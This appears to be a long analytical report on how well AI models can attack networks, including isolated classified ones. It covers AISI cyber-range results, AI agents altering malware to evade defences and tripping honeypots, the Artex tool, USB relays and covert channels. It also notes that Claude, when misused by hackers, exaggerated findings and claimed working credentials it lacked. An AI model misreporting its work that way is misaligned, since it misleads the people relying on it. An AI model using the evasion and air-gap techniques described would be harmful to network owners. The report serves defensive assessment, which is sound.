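The ranges measure how well a model can take over a network once it has a foothold. Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder has a 2% chance of gaining a foothold this year, a 10% chance of then taking over the network, and a 50% chance of getting the data out after that. The overall risk is 0.1%. If an AI model raises the chance of takeover to 90%, the overall risk rises ninefold to 0.9%, even though the chance of gaining a foothold is still 2%. Isolation makes it harder to gain a foothold and to get data out, but does little to stop an intruder who is already inside from taking over the network.

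*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, covers more of the attack and includes some defences. It tests how well AI systems get in, using 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities, and how well they spread, using eight imitation company networks with 156 machines. The best of the six systems tested in June 2026, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. These scores are much lower than AISI's, partly because the model had to find hidden entry points and some of the networks were defended. Several networks contained honeypots, fake machines that exist only to reveal an intruder, and the AI systems often set them off. The systems also altered their malicious code to get past defensive software, and they found a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program.

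Liu and colleagues then gave the systems hints. More concrete information, such as the network's layout and known flaws, raised GPT-5.5's success rate inside the networks from 31.7% to 46.3%. An insider could therefore help an AI attacker considerably by leaking a network diagram or a list of overdue patches, even without stealing secret documents.

### A hardened network

By summer, models had improved on the spring results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones on an average run, The Decoder reported. AISI had by then started building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The range has separate corporate, management and research accounts, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or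 encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on its machines. AISI deliberately did not build in an attack route for the models to find.

The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the administrator in charge of the research section. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had done this in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, with one more cut short by an unrelated fault (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These results mean that takeover from this starting point has become the normal outcome, though GPT-6.2 Astra could still fail sometimes. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in all 12 runs about once in every 20 sets of 12.

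Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, less than half the time and cost of GPT-6 Astra's. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours, perhaps the time of a single fast run. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

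The test still had large gaps:

- The router had a configuration error that let the models reach protected internal services directly, when AISI had meant them to take over some outer machines first.
- Nobody was on duty to respond to alarms, human or AI.
- AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that makes login credentials harder to steal, because they didn't work well in the simulation.
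- The machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later.
- The models ran without the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work.

AISI also warned that the range was small and entirely on-premises, whereas most organisations now rely on outside cloud services to manage logins. That makes the result less relevant to a company but more relevant to a classified network, because a single-site network with no outside link can't use those services either. AISI also ran the tests with the internet off, so the models couldn't look anything up. A Top Secret laboratory with a few dozen computers may resemble Zero Energy more than the average British company does.

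The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also quotes him saying that they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies' current networks on their own.

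### Staying hidden

Evasion seems to be the skill in which models have improved least. The security firm Irregular independently tested GPT-6 Astra and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model had no success against fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with Zero Energy unless the two organisations mean different things by "hardened".

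Defenders can exploit this weakness by using several alarms. An intruder with a 52% chance of slipping past each of five independent alarms gets past all of them less than 4% of the time. Irregular's 52% figure is an average over tasks, so this is only a rough guide. Alarms should work well on classified networks because the operators know who is supposed to be there and which programs they use. How well agencies watch their networks in practice is mostly secret.

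Alarms help less when the intruder uses a zero-day, a flaw that nobody knew existed. Fortune (2026) reported that in an OpenAI test that contained 20 serious vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an attack. Before the release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level. One way to reach that level is to develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.

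### Models that anyone can run

OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse customers, monitor what they do and close their accounts, but nobody can do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2, the better of the two, matched closed models released four months earlier on AISI's separate skill tasks, but was nearly seven months behind on The Last Ones. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking skills during 2027, so a protection that depends on American companies keeping control of their models may last only about a year.

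Open-weight models are also useful for attacking isolated networks. An AI agent normally sends each step of its work to a model in a data centre, which it can't reach from a network with no outside link. The attacker would have to run the model inside the network, and companies like OpenAI don't release copies of their best models. An attacker could in principle bring in an open-weight model on a disc, although a strong one needs far more computing power than an office PC has. It is easier to run the model outside and carry in only the malware it writes.

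### The Mythos test on classified systems

Warner said at a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into" almost all classified systems. He was arguing that the government should require tests of advanced models before their release. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. The claim therefore passed from the testers to Rudd and then to Warner before it reached the public.

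The anonymous official gave the narrower account, that flaws were found but not necessarily exploited within hours, twelve days later. The official said Anthropic had carried out the test with US intelligence agencies as part of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in critical software before attackers do. The Associated Press reported that the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) adds that the White House and the Defense Department did not immediately respond to questions.

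The NSA hadn't confirmed a breach, and there was no sign of an outside attacker, but by then people on social media had turned the senator's remark into news of a confirmed breach. Shashank Joshi, the Economist journalist whose article had spread Warner's words, wrote that "it would be a mistake to read that literally". Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* recounts that Joshi thought the result must have depended on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions, and regretted not having added caveats. Joshi's explanation is a well-informed guess, but Joshi didn't claim to have seen the test results.

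Nobody has published the details that would settle how worrying the test was.

| Unknown | More worrying answer | Less worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| What "broke into" meant | Mythos took control of systems or read secret files | Mythos produced a list of flaws |
| Live systems or replicas | Live: it got past the monitoring and staff that were really there | Replicas: the copies may have lacked both |
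| Starting access | Outside: it crossed the isolation by itself | Inside: it tested only the internal defences |
| Source code | None: a foreign intelligence service could attempt the same | Full: an attacker would first have to get hold of the code |
| Human help | None: an attacker could repeat the attack on many networks at once | Experts chose targets and corrected mistakes: the test measured a skilled team with a good tool |
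| Model version | An early one: today's models would probably do better | The newest one: few attackers had anything similar in June |

What the test shows depends most on the access Mythos started with. A model in Anthropic's data centre can't reach a network that has no connection to the internet, so the testers very likely either installed Mythos on the classified side or connected it to a copy of the network. If so, the test measured whether Mythos could take over a network after gaining a foothold, as AISI's ranges do, and Mythos did not break through any network's isolation. Nothing in the public accounts suggests the more worrying alternative, that it attacked from an unclassified network through a cross-domain guard.

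Testing a copy of a system would be normal practice. AISI used several models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. It pointed them at a staging version, a working duplicate that engineers use for trials, and found and fixed several real problems in two weeks. A staging version runs the original's software but doesn't have its users, and often no one monitors it for intruders.

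Someone also has to check what the model reports. In a Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, according to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025). A red team would normally confirm each break-in before reporting it to a general, but a count reported hastily from a test may include some that nobody confirmed.

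The official's version is easy to believe. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* mentions that two British pilot schemes used advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government systems, and there is no reason to think that American classified software is much less vulnerable. Warner's version is also plausible if "broke into" means taking over from the inside. Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts that April, and a red team could have given it a better start and more help. Either way, the test probably doesn't measure well how effectively isolation keeps intruders out, but it is a fairly good warning that little may stop them once they are in.

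### Artex and the break-ins of autumn 2026

The best-documented AI attacks on real systems use a tool called Artex. A Chinese engineer published it in July 2026 for security teams to probe their own networks, and hackers soon adapted it. Artex has no AI model of its own. According to International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks*, it connects to outside models and directs AI agents to scan a target, look for weaknesses, steal passwords and move further in. The copies that attackers controlled most often used Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. The engineer took the code down on 8 October, but by then many people had copies.

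RedState's *The FBI Just Issued a Chilling Warning About ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) reproduces the summary of the FBI's 13 November advisory. The FBI said attackers had been using Artex since at least August. In the fastest cases, they went from picking a target to having privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also emphasised that people with little technical skill could now attack many targets at once.

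iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that a Chinese espionage group, which the security firm CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used the AI hacking tool Artex against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine. In another campaign, attackers tried to enter the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 customers of the software company ConnectWise, and investigators found that they had compromised at least 162. The known success rates are therefore about 4% and 7%, though both could be undercounts. These rates would be poor for a spy who needs to get into one particular organisation, but excellent for one who will accept any organisation that can be breached.

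Artex typically bombards a target with exploits for known flaws that the owner hasn't patched. It is much less sophisticated than the models on Zero Energy, and easier to detect. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that builds hacking tools, says users of such tools are "trading off on stealth" and "trading off on depth" (Constantin 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). CISA has responded to numerous incidents of this kind, some of them at federal agencies, and found that the tools don't necessarily produce new attacks but let attackers use old ones faster and on more targets (Fakti, *Chinese Hackers Suspected of Breaches at CIA and FBI*).

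The CIA research system that hackers entered that autumn is used for open-source intelligence, the study of public and commercially available material. The breach also affected the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). In late November, people familiar with the case told the New York Times that they believed the hackers had used Artex, though investigators did not yet know who was responsible. By 4 December, officials were "quite confident" that the hackers had ties to China, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026).

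Officials sounded less sure about the breach of the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country use to share information about suspects. In November, two sources told CNN that this breach did not appear to be related to the one at the spy agencies (WSOC-TV, 2026). By December, some officials and outside experts thought China-linked hackers had probably also used Artex against the FBI database and the Agriculture Department. China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations.

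Hackers breached Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud computing platform, in early 2026, months before Artex became public, but news of the breach emerged only in November. The Associated Press (2026) gave no indication that the hackers had used AI, so the incident does not belong among the AI break-ins. A person familiar with it called it a minor nuisance that touched no classified or mission-critical systems.

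| System | AI use | Link to China | Classified data reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, ODNI and NGA open-source system | Officials believe Artex | Officials "quite confident" | No, according to officials |
| FBI crime database | Artex likely, according to some officials and experts | Likely | None reported |
| Agriculture Department | Artex likely, according to some officials and experts | Likely | None reported |
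| Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command | Artex, according to unnamed sources | None stated | None reported; sources called it low-impact |
| Air Force Cloud One | None stated | None stated | No, according to one unnamed person |

No agency has published evidence that would let outsiders check any entry in the table, and nearly all of the information comes from anonymous sources. Microsoft has independently linked Artex to Chinese state-aligned groups, which fits the pattern. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* reports that it was unclear whether the break-ins amounted to more than the opportunistic probing that China has done for years, but that officials found it unusual for so many to succeed in different places at once.

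### What an unclassified system can reveal

The agencies' open-source system held mostly material that anyone could look up or buy, but the records of how it was used may be more sensitive. Defence24's *CIA and ODNI intelligence systems hacked* (2026) lists search histories, saved queries and analysts' notes among the things such a system could expose, but adds that nobody has confirmed whether the hackers obtained any.

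If an analyst spends three weeks using public web pages to look up the tides at one small port, satellite pictures of its eastern pier and the owners of two cargo ships that call there, someone who reads the search history learns that the United States is interested in that pier, roughly when the interest began, and perhaps that a source had mentioned it the day before. They can then move whatever is on the pier or start looking for the source. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress told the news site Nextgov that such searches offer "a solid look at U.S. intelligence priorities and blind spots" (Hackaday, 2026). The blind spots may be more useful to an adversary than the priorities, because the adversary can put things where nobody is searching.

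Cloud One raises a similar problem because it handles logistics, maintenance records, weapons tracking and personnel data. Ten thousand maintenance records might show which Air Force squadrons could fly next month, even if a single record reveals little. The classification rules recognise that a compilation can be secret when its parts are not, but a hacker compiles the records after stealing them, quickly if an AI model does the sorting, and no official is there to mark the result as secret.

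Moving classified documents into a safe doesn't prevent either leak. The analyst still has to search the internet, and those searches could reveal the subject of a paper file even if nobody opens the safe. Agencies can delete search histories early and keep analysts' notes on a closed network, which is somewhat inconvenient but much less so than using paper.

### The evidence at each degree of isolation

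All the public evidence of AI tools succeeding against real governments involves internet-connected systems. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports an NCSC finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, a phishing message, misuse of a valid account or a flaw in a remote-access service. An AI agent can try all four continuously and from anywhere. If owners can't scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, Haigh advises them to replace it or take it offline, and until then to assume that someone may already have broken in.

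A closed network over encrypted links has no public-facing applications, so Artex would have nothing to scan with its usual method. An attacker could still misuse valid accounts, and would need a foothold through only one of SIPRNet's many users. The results on Zero Energy then become relevant, and a 15-hour takeover could start on a Friday evening and finish before anyone comes in on Saturday afternoon. Nobody has publicly tested a model on a network of this size, which has more targets and presumably better monitoring. The details of the Mythos test matter because it may have used a network this large.

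An attacker with a foothold on a single-site network could be just as likely to take it over, because the site may well resemble Zero Energy. But getting the foothold is much harder, because the attacker has to reach someone or something in one building. Getting the data out is also much harder. The attacker's need for computing power helps the defender too, unless the site has installed AI servers for its own staff, which an intruder might use.

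The range results hardly apply to a standalone computer, because an attacker has no second machine to move to. The flaw-finding results are still relevant, because a model outside can study the same word processor or PDF reader that the computer runs, find a zero-day in it and build a document that exploits it. Someone would then have to carry the document in. No public test has measured how often this would work.

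An AI model cannot attack paper or a disc locked in a safe. Once somebody puts the disc into a computer, however, it is as exposed as that computer.

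## How malware and data cross an air gap

Isolated computers still need files from outside, and spies have exploited those deliveries for about 20 years. To steal data from an isolated machine, an attacker usually has to get malicious code in, have it work without live direction, and get the results out. Reliably blocking any one of these steps stops such a theft. However, a saboteur doesn't need to get anything out, and a spy who picks up a screen's radio noise from the next building doesn't need malicious code.

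### Agent.BTZ and the ban on USB drives

In 2008, somebody plugged an infected flash drive into an American military laptop at a post in the Middle East. The malware, later named Agent.BTZ, got onto a network run by Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, disclosed the breach two years later in *Foreign Affairs*. According to Telegraf's *Cea mai importantă intruziune în computerele armatei SUA*, Lynn wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive, and that it had spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) notes that many experts blame the Russian hacking group Turla, but others are unconvinced.

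Malware on an unclassified network can't reach SIPRNet by cable, so it depends on people using the same drive on both. In an interview excerpted by Drudge Retort, a man named Henkel says Air Force pilots did this. They had once carried their mission plans on CDs, first to a classified computer and then to the aircraft, but later switched to flash drives. The switch mattered because a finished write-once CD can bring malware in but can't take anything back, while a flash drive can pick up new files from any computer it's plugged into. Staff in Afghanistan bought drives from shops in Kabul, and Henkel says America's enemies began selling infected ones to local vendors. He was 22 and very junior, and the majors and colonels he warned ignored him.

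It is less clear how much data Agent.BTZ got out. *AgentBTZ*, in the Substack newsletter FirstFactCheck, describes a file that the malware left on every drive, with details of the computer it had infected. An isolated computer could therefore have leaked data through a drive that somebody later plugged into a connected computer. Lynn wrote only that data could be transferred to servers under foreign control, and the Pentagon has not published how much classified material, if any, got out.

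In November 2008, US Strategic Command banned flash drives and other removable media from military networks. The clean-up took about 14 months, and in February 2010 the command began to allow approved drives for work that units could not do any other way. A US Air Force reference card shows how one unit applies the rule. Nobody may use removable media without prior approval, and anyone who finds an unauthorised drive must secure it and not plug it into anything else. Violators lose their accounts and must repeat their annual training.

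In 2011 a virus got into ground equipment that supports drone pilots at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, although limits on thumb drives had been in force for a year. The virus did no damage and probably arrived when somebody swapped a hard drive, General Robert Kehler said in remarks reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. People also kept using flash drives. In 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general found that staff in the missile-defence programme had left flash drives holding classified data unencrypted, according to *Poor cybersecurity leaves U.S. open to missile attacks, Pentagon watchdog says* (Johnson, 2018).

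### Stuxnet and malware that works alone

Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in June 2010, could operate without contact with its makers. It attacked the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran, where the control computers had no internet connection. Most investigators believe that the United States and Israel built it, though neither has admitted this. It reached the plant on removable drives, probably through contractors. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) traced the recorded infections back to five organisations in Iran.

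The program exploited four zero-day vulnerabilities, including one in how Windows handled shortcut files. It checked each machine for a particular arrangement of Siemens industrial controllers. Where it found one, it changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid the change from the operators. Elsewhere it did little except spread. The attack probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Because its aim was damage, it did not need to send data back out of the network.

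To write such a program, its makers had to learn the plant's equipment in detail beforehand and settle every decision in advance. An AI model running inside the target could make some of those decisions on the spot. Researchers at New York University demonstrated part of this in 2025 with Ransomware 3.0, a prototype that used open-weight models to explore a computer, pick out valuable files and write fresh attack code for each victim. Nobody has publicly shown malware doing this on an isolated network, and size is an obstacle. A fairly small model with 20 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up

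20 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 0.5 bytes = 10 gigabytes.

A small AI model of about ten gigabytes fits on a cheap flash drive, but it is about 20,000 times the size of Stuxnet. Defenders can search for unexpected files of that size, or for a PC whose processor is running at full load at three in the morning. These checks will work less well as small models improve.

### USB drives as a relay

Spies usually want more control than Stuxnet's makers had, so they send instructions on the USB drives. ESET compared all 17 malware toolkits it knew had targeted air-gapped networks. All of them ran on Windows, did some kind of spying, and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. More than three-quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on the Windows feature that starts programs automatically from a drive. About half could only send data out, so they worked through a fixed list of things to steal,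 while the others could also receive commands.

Usually, attackers first infect an internet-connected PC, often by email, and wait for an employee to carry a drive from it to the isolated machine. More rarely, no connected computer is involved, and ESET concluded that in such cases someone on site must have prepared the drive and collected the results. Guards and scanners are less effective against an accomplice, who breaks the rules deliberately.

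A group called GoldenJackal used the usual arrangement against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019. According to ESET's reconstruction, malware on a connected PC copied itself to each new drive, probably disguised as a folder so that somebody would click on it. On the isolated PC, it recorded details of the machine. When the drive came back, the connected PC sent those details to the attackers, who sent back more programs. On the drive's next trip, these ran on the isolated PC without anyone clicking. ESET had the courier program to study, so the relay is well documented. It only inferred the components that put the malware on the drive and copied files off the isolated PC, though the inference that files were stolen is strong. It never learned how the attackers got into the first computer. Between May 2022 and March 2024, the group used a second, more flexible toolkit against a national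 government organisation in the European Union.

Attackers still use this method. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a North Korean campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. One tool turned flash drives into a two-way relay, and another hid the victim's files and put malicious shortcuts with the same names in their place. Park learned what the tools could do by reverse-engineering them, and did not identify any isolated network they had entered. Trend Micro had earlier tracked a group that targeted the isolated networks of the Taiwanese and Philippine armed forces with similar malware.

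Not every worm that spreads by USB is meant for isolated machines. In June 2025 Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, traced an infection at a government body in Southeast Asia to what was probably a USB drive, but nothing in its account suggests that the network was air-gapped. IBM's *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor* describes another worm from the same year that checks a device's internet address and runs only if the device is in Thailand. A computer with no internet connection would probably fail that check.

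Relays are slow. AISI's test network The Last Ones took 32 steps to take over. If each step needed a reply from outside, and staff made two round trips a week with a drive, the attack would last 16 weeks, and every trip would be another chance to scan the drive. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network in about 15 hours because it got the result of each action immediately. Every relay described here has to wait for replies from outside, but attackers would regain much of that speed if they could put a capable model on the isolated side.

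AI has already made it easier to get malware onto isolated computers. Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws in how its software handles shortcut files in the decade before ESET's review, and attackers who relied on a patched flaw had to find another. AI models can probably now do that search. There is no public case yet of malware crossing an air gap this way with a flaw that AI discovered, but one might well go unnoticed, because security companies learn of new malware mostly from reports that their products send back, and isolated computers send none.

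### Japan's counterfeit drives

In February 2025, someone at the Japanese army's Middle Army headquarters in Itami, near Osaka, noticed a computer running slowly. Investigators tested eight flash drives and found the same malware on six. Staff had plugged the drives into more than 50 computers over nearly a year, and almost half of those computers handled classified data, including troop movements. This account comes from *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* (Cluley, 2026), which summarises leaked documents that the newspaper Nikkei obtained.

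Japan's forces routinely use flash drives to move data between a system connected to the internet and one that is not. *隨身碟藏中國病毒 自衛隊系統遭侵入1年未察覺*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that some of these drives were infected fakes, each containing a cheap memory card with about a quarter of the capacity displayed. The army normally checks drives for viruses when it buys them and again when staff use them, but both checks failed because somebody had set the antivirus software to skip these drives. In May 2026 an officer could not explain why the software had been set that way.

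The defence ministry said the malware was an old type that only copied itself, and that it had found no leak and no spread to the connected systems. This is compatible with the leaked documents, because plugging the drive into 50 computers wouldn't necessarily have infected them. In September 2026 the army announced that a service member had brought the drive in, against its rules, and that it could not find out where the drive had come from (Jiji Press' *Malware-Infected USB Brought in by GSDF Member*). The headquarters had nevertheless registered the drive as official equipment during the relief work after the Noto earthquake of January 2024. The leaked documents had said that Ishikawa Prefecture supplied the drives, but the prefecture found no record of buying them.

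An American security company had linked the malware to a Chinese hacking group. However, online shops were selling the same kind of counterfeit to anyone, and the malware had also appeared in Japanese factories and research centres. That looks more like a contaminated product than an operation aimed at the Middle Army. This is not very reassuring, because malware would then have reached a closed military system without anyone targeting it. Staff noticed the malware only because a computer was slow, and a better-written program might not have slowed it.

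The army has promised to record where each drive comes from and check it at every use, and it is looking for other irregular drives (三村, 2026, *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず*). The government also ordered a nationwide audit of local governments' USB use (Seo, 2026, *Japan to Launch Nationwide Audit After Malware-Infested USB Breach in China-Linked Case*).

### Controls on removable media

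The basic defence is a scanning station, a separate computer that checks every disc or drive before anyone uses it on the isolated network. Good stations use several scanners and convert files to simpler formats, as cross-domain guards do. Administrators can also disable USB ports in software, or fill them with glue, and leave one supervised computer that accepts media. In ITPro's *Infected USB caused biggest US military breach ever*, Ash Patel of the security company Stonesoft recommended locking down the ports completely. ESET adds that up-to-date security software on the isolated machines can block several types of exploit, but updating it means carrying in more files.

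A rough calculation shows how much scanning helps. Suppose that staff make 10,000 transfers a year and that one in 10,000 carries malware that would take hold. The chance of at least one infection in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

A scanner that catches 90% of the malware reduces this chance to about 10%. If attackers use AI to write new malware for each target and the scanner then catches only half, the chance rises to 39%. Cutting the number of transfers to 1,000 lowers the chance to 10% without any scanner, and AI does not make that measure less effective. Sites that want to withstand better malware should therefore first identify which transfers they can stop making.

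A common rule for transfers out requires one person to prepare the disc and another to check its contents, so a thief needs an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. Write-once discs also help, because nothing on the isolated side can add files to an incoming disc, which breaks the relay that GoldenJackal used. A log of every transfer lets investigators find the machines an infected drive was connected to, though it won't stop a theft. These precautions take time and work badly in emergencies. The Japanese drives entered service during disaster relief, when people were in a hurry.

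### Tampered hardware and software updates

Careful staff can still bring in malware if it is hidden in something they have good reason to trust. Kaspersky (2024) found malicious code in the access software of a secure USB drive that a government body in Southeast Asia had developed to move files between sensitive machines. The code was designed to steal files from the drive's protected section and to spread to other drives of the same type. Kaspersky (2023) had found a similar campaign, TetrisPhantom, against another secure drive used by governments in the Asia-Pacific region, and a rule allowing only approved drives would not have kept out the malware in either case.

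Hardware can arrive with a hidden radio that sends data across an air gap. In 1984 the NSA shipped equipment home from the American embassy in Moscow, X-rayed it, and found Soviet bugs in 16 electric typewriters. The bugs sensed what the typist typed and sent it by radio to listeners nearby. The typewriters were not connected to any network, and the embassy's staff may have considered them the safe choice. The New York Times reported in 2014 that the NSA itself had hidden small radios in USB plugs and circuit boards to reach computers that were not online. In some cases, a briefcase-sized relay station could pick up the signal from miles away.

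Software updates pose a corresponding problem. In 2020 Russian spies hid malware in an update for SolarWinds, a network-management product, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The malware then contacted the spies' server for instructions. An isolated network that installed the update would also have been infected, because the update was a genuine file with a valid signature and would have passed through a diode or a scanning station. But the malware could not have contacted the server from there, so the isolation would still have protected the network's secrets.

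Most claims about AI's effect here are inferences. In the best-known recent attempt on free software, somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing helpfully to the compression tool XZ Utils before adding a back door, which an engineer discovered in 2024. An AI agent could maintain dozens of such identities at once. A site could also use AI models to read every line of an update before installing it, which no agency has enough people to do. Hardware is harder to check in bulk because somebody has to open or X-ray each device and compare it with one known to be clean. Buyers can make tampering less likely by picking equipment at random from a shop's ordinary stock, because an adversary then doesn't know which box to tamper with.

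### Emanations

A computer can leak data without any malware. The changing currents in its cables and circuits give off weak radio waves, and a listener with a good antenna can sometimes use them to work out what the machine is processing. TEMPEST is the American code name for this problem and for the defences against it.

Electronic equipment can leak data through the signals it radiates. Engineers at Bell Telephone noticed this during the Second World War, when an encryption machine they had built for the army produced spikes on an oscilloscope in another part of the laboratory. The army was sceptical, so the engineers recorded signals for an hour from a building about 80 feet away across a New York street and recovered about 75% of the secret text, according to a declassified NSA history. The encryption was sound, but the machine had radiated the message while encrypting it. In 1985 the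 Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed publicly that a modified television could display the contents of a computer screen some distance away.

Screens are a good target because a monitor redraws its picture about 60 times a second, so it emits the same signal 3,600 times when a page is left open for one minute. Averaging these copies reduces the noise, which differs in each one. Averaging N copies improves the ratio of signal power to noise power by a factor of N, so here the improvement is up to 3,600-fold, or about 36 decibels. A report that somebody reads slowly is therefore more exposed than a video, because the video's picture keeps changing.

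HDMI cables made interception harder for a while because they encode the picture digitally, which complicates the link between a pixel and its radio noise. *Deep-TEMPEST* (2024), by researchers at Uruguay's University of the Republic, describes a neural network that reconstructs a screen from its radio signal. The researchers trained it on pairs of signals and the screens that produced them, some recorded and some simulated, until it could reconstruct screens it had not seen. Software then read the text in the reconstructions and got about 30% of the characters wrong, an error rate more than 60 percentage points lower than that of earlier publicly available methods.

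With a 30% character error rate, a reader can get the gist of a memo but can't rely on exact details. If errors were independent, an eight-digit grid reference would be entirely correct only 0.7<sup>8</sup>, or about 6%, of the time. The experiment also used an unshielded computer and a nearby antenna. A neural network can make better use of a faint signal, but it can't recover information that noise has destroyed. It may fill the gaps with plausible guesses, which a spy would have trouble telling from the real text.

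Sound leaks information in a similar way. Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad reported in 2023 that a neural network could identify 95% of the keys pressed on a laptop from a recording made by a phone beside it. At that rate, it would get every character of a 12-character password right a little over half the time. Better signal recovery is the only change on these paths that researchers have demonstrated directly, and only in laboratories. Intelligence agencies may have had equally good methods for years.

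The defences are shielding and distance, and neither depends on how clever the listener's software is. A room shielded to 100 decibels, a common standard for the most sensitive work, lets out one ten-billionth of the radio power. In open air, power falls with the square of distance, so the shielding is equivalent to moving a listener from 10 metres away to

10 m × √(10<sup>10</sup>) = 1,000 km.

Even if AI improved a listener's reception by 20 decibels, a large gain, 80 decibels of shielding would remain. These figures assume the door is shut and no cable carries the signal out through the wall. Shielding is expensive, so NATO also grades equipment by how close a listener could get, from about one metre to about 100 metres. A military base with a fence far from its buildings can therefore use ordinary computers where an embassy on a busy street can't.

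### Covert channels

In a covert channel, malware on the isolated machine deliberately varies the computer's radio signals, sound or light in a pattern that a nearby receiver turns back into data. Passive eavesdropping needs no access to the computer, but a covert channel works only after somebody has put malware on it. An attacker can use the channel to get data out when no drive will be carried back out.

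Most of the research comes from Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) examines whether air gaps can protect personal data such as medical records and biometrics. Guri's team has demonstrated dozens of channels, including BitWhisper (2015), Fansmitter (2016), AIR-FI (2020), and PIXHELL and RAMBO (both 2024). The table gives their best reported speeds and how long each would take to send a 256-bit encryption key or 100 kilobytes of text (roughly 16,000 words).

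| Channel | What carries the data | Top speed | Range | 256-bit key | 100 kB of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitWhisper | Heat, sensed by a neighbouring PC | 8 bits an hour | 40 cm | 32 hours | 11 years |
| Fansmitter | Fan noise | 900 bits an hour | 8 m | 17 minutes | 37 days |
| PIXHELL | Sound from a screen's components | 20 bits a second | 2 m | 13 seconds | 11 hours |
| AIR-FI | Radio waves from memory chips, in the Wi-Fi band | 100 bits a second | Several metres | 3 seconds | 2 hours |
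| RAMBO | Radio waves from memory chips | 1,000 bits a second | 3 m, or 7 m at lower speeds | Under a second | 13 minutes |

Distance costs speed. PowerHammer (2018), another of Guri's channels, varies a computer's power consumption. It reached 1,000 bits a second when the listener tapped the cable feeding the computer, but only 10 at the building's main electrical panel, which is an easier place for a spy to reach. The time to send a file is

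time = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second.

Sending 100 kilobytes takes about 13 minutes at 1,000 bits a second and 22 hours at 10 bits a second. A 5-megabyte file, such as a report with a few photographs, takes 11 hours at the faster speed and 46 days at the slower one. Someone has to keep a receiver in place throughout the transfer. Copying the same file to a flash drive takes less than a second, which is probably why spies prefer flash drives.

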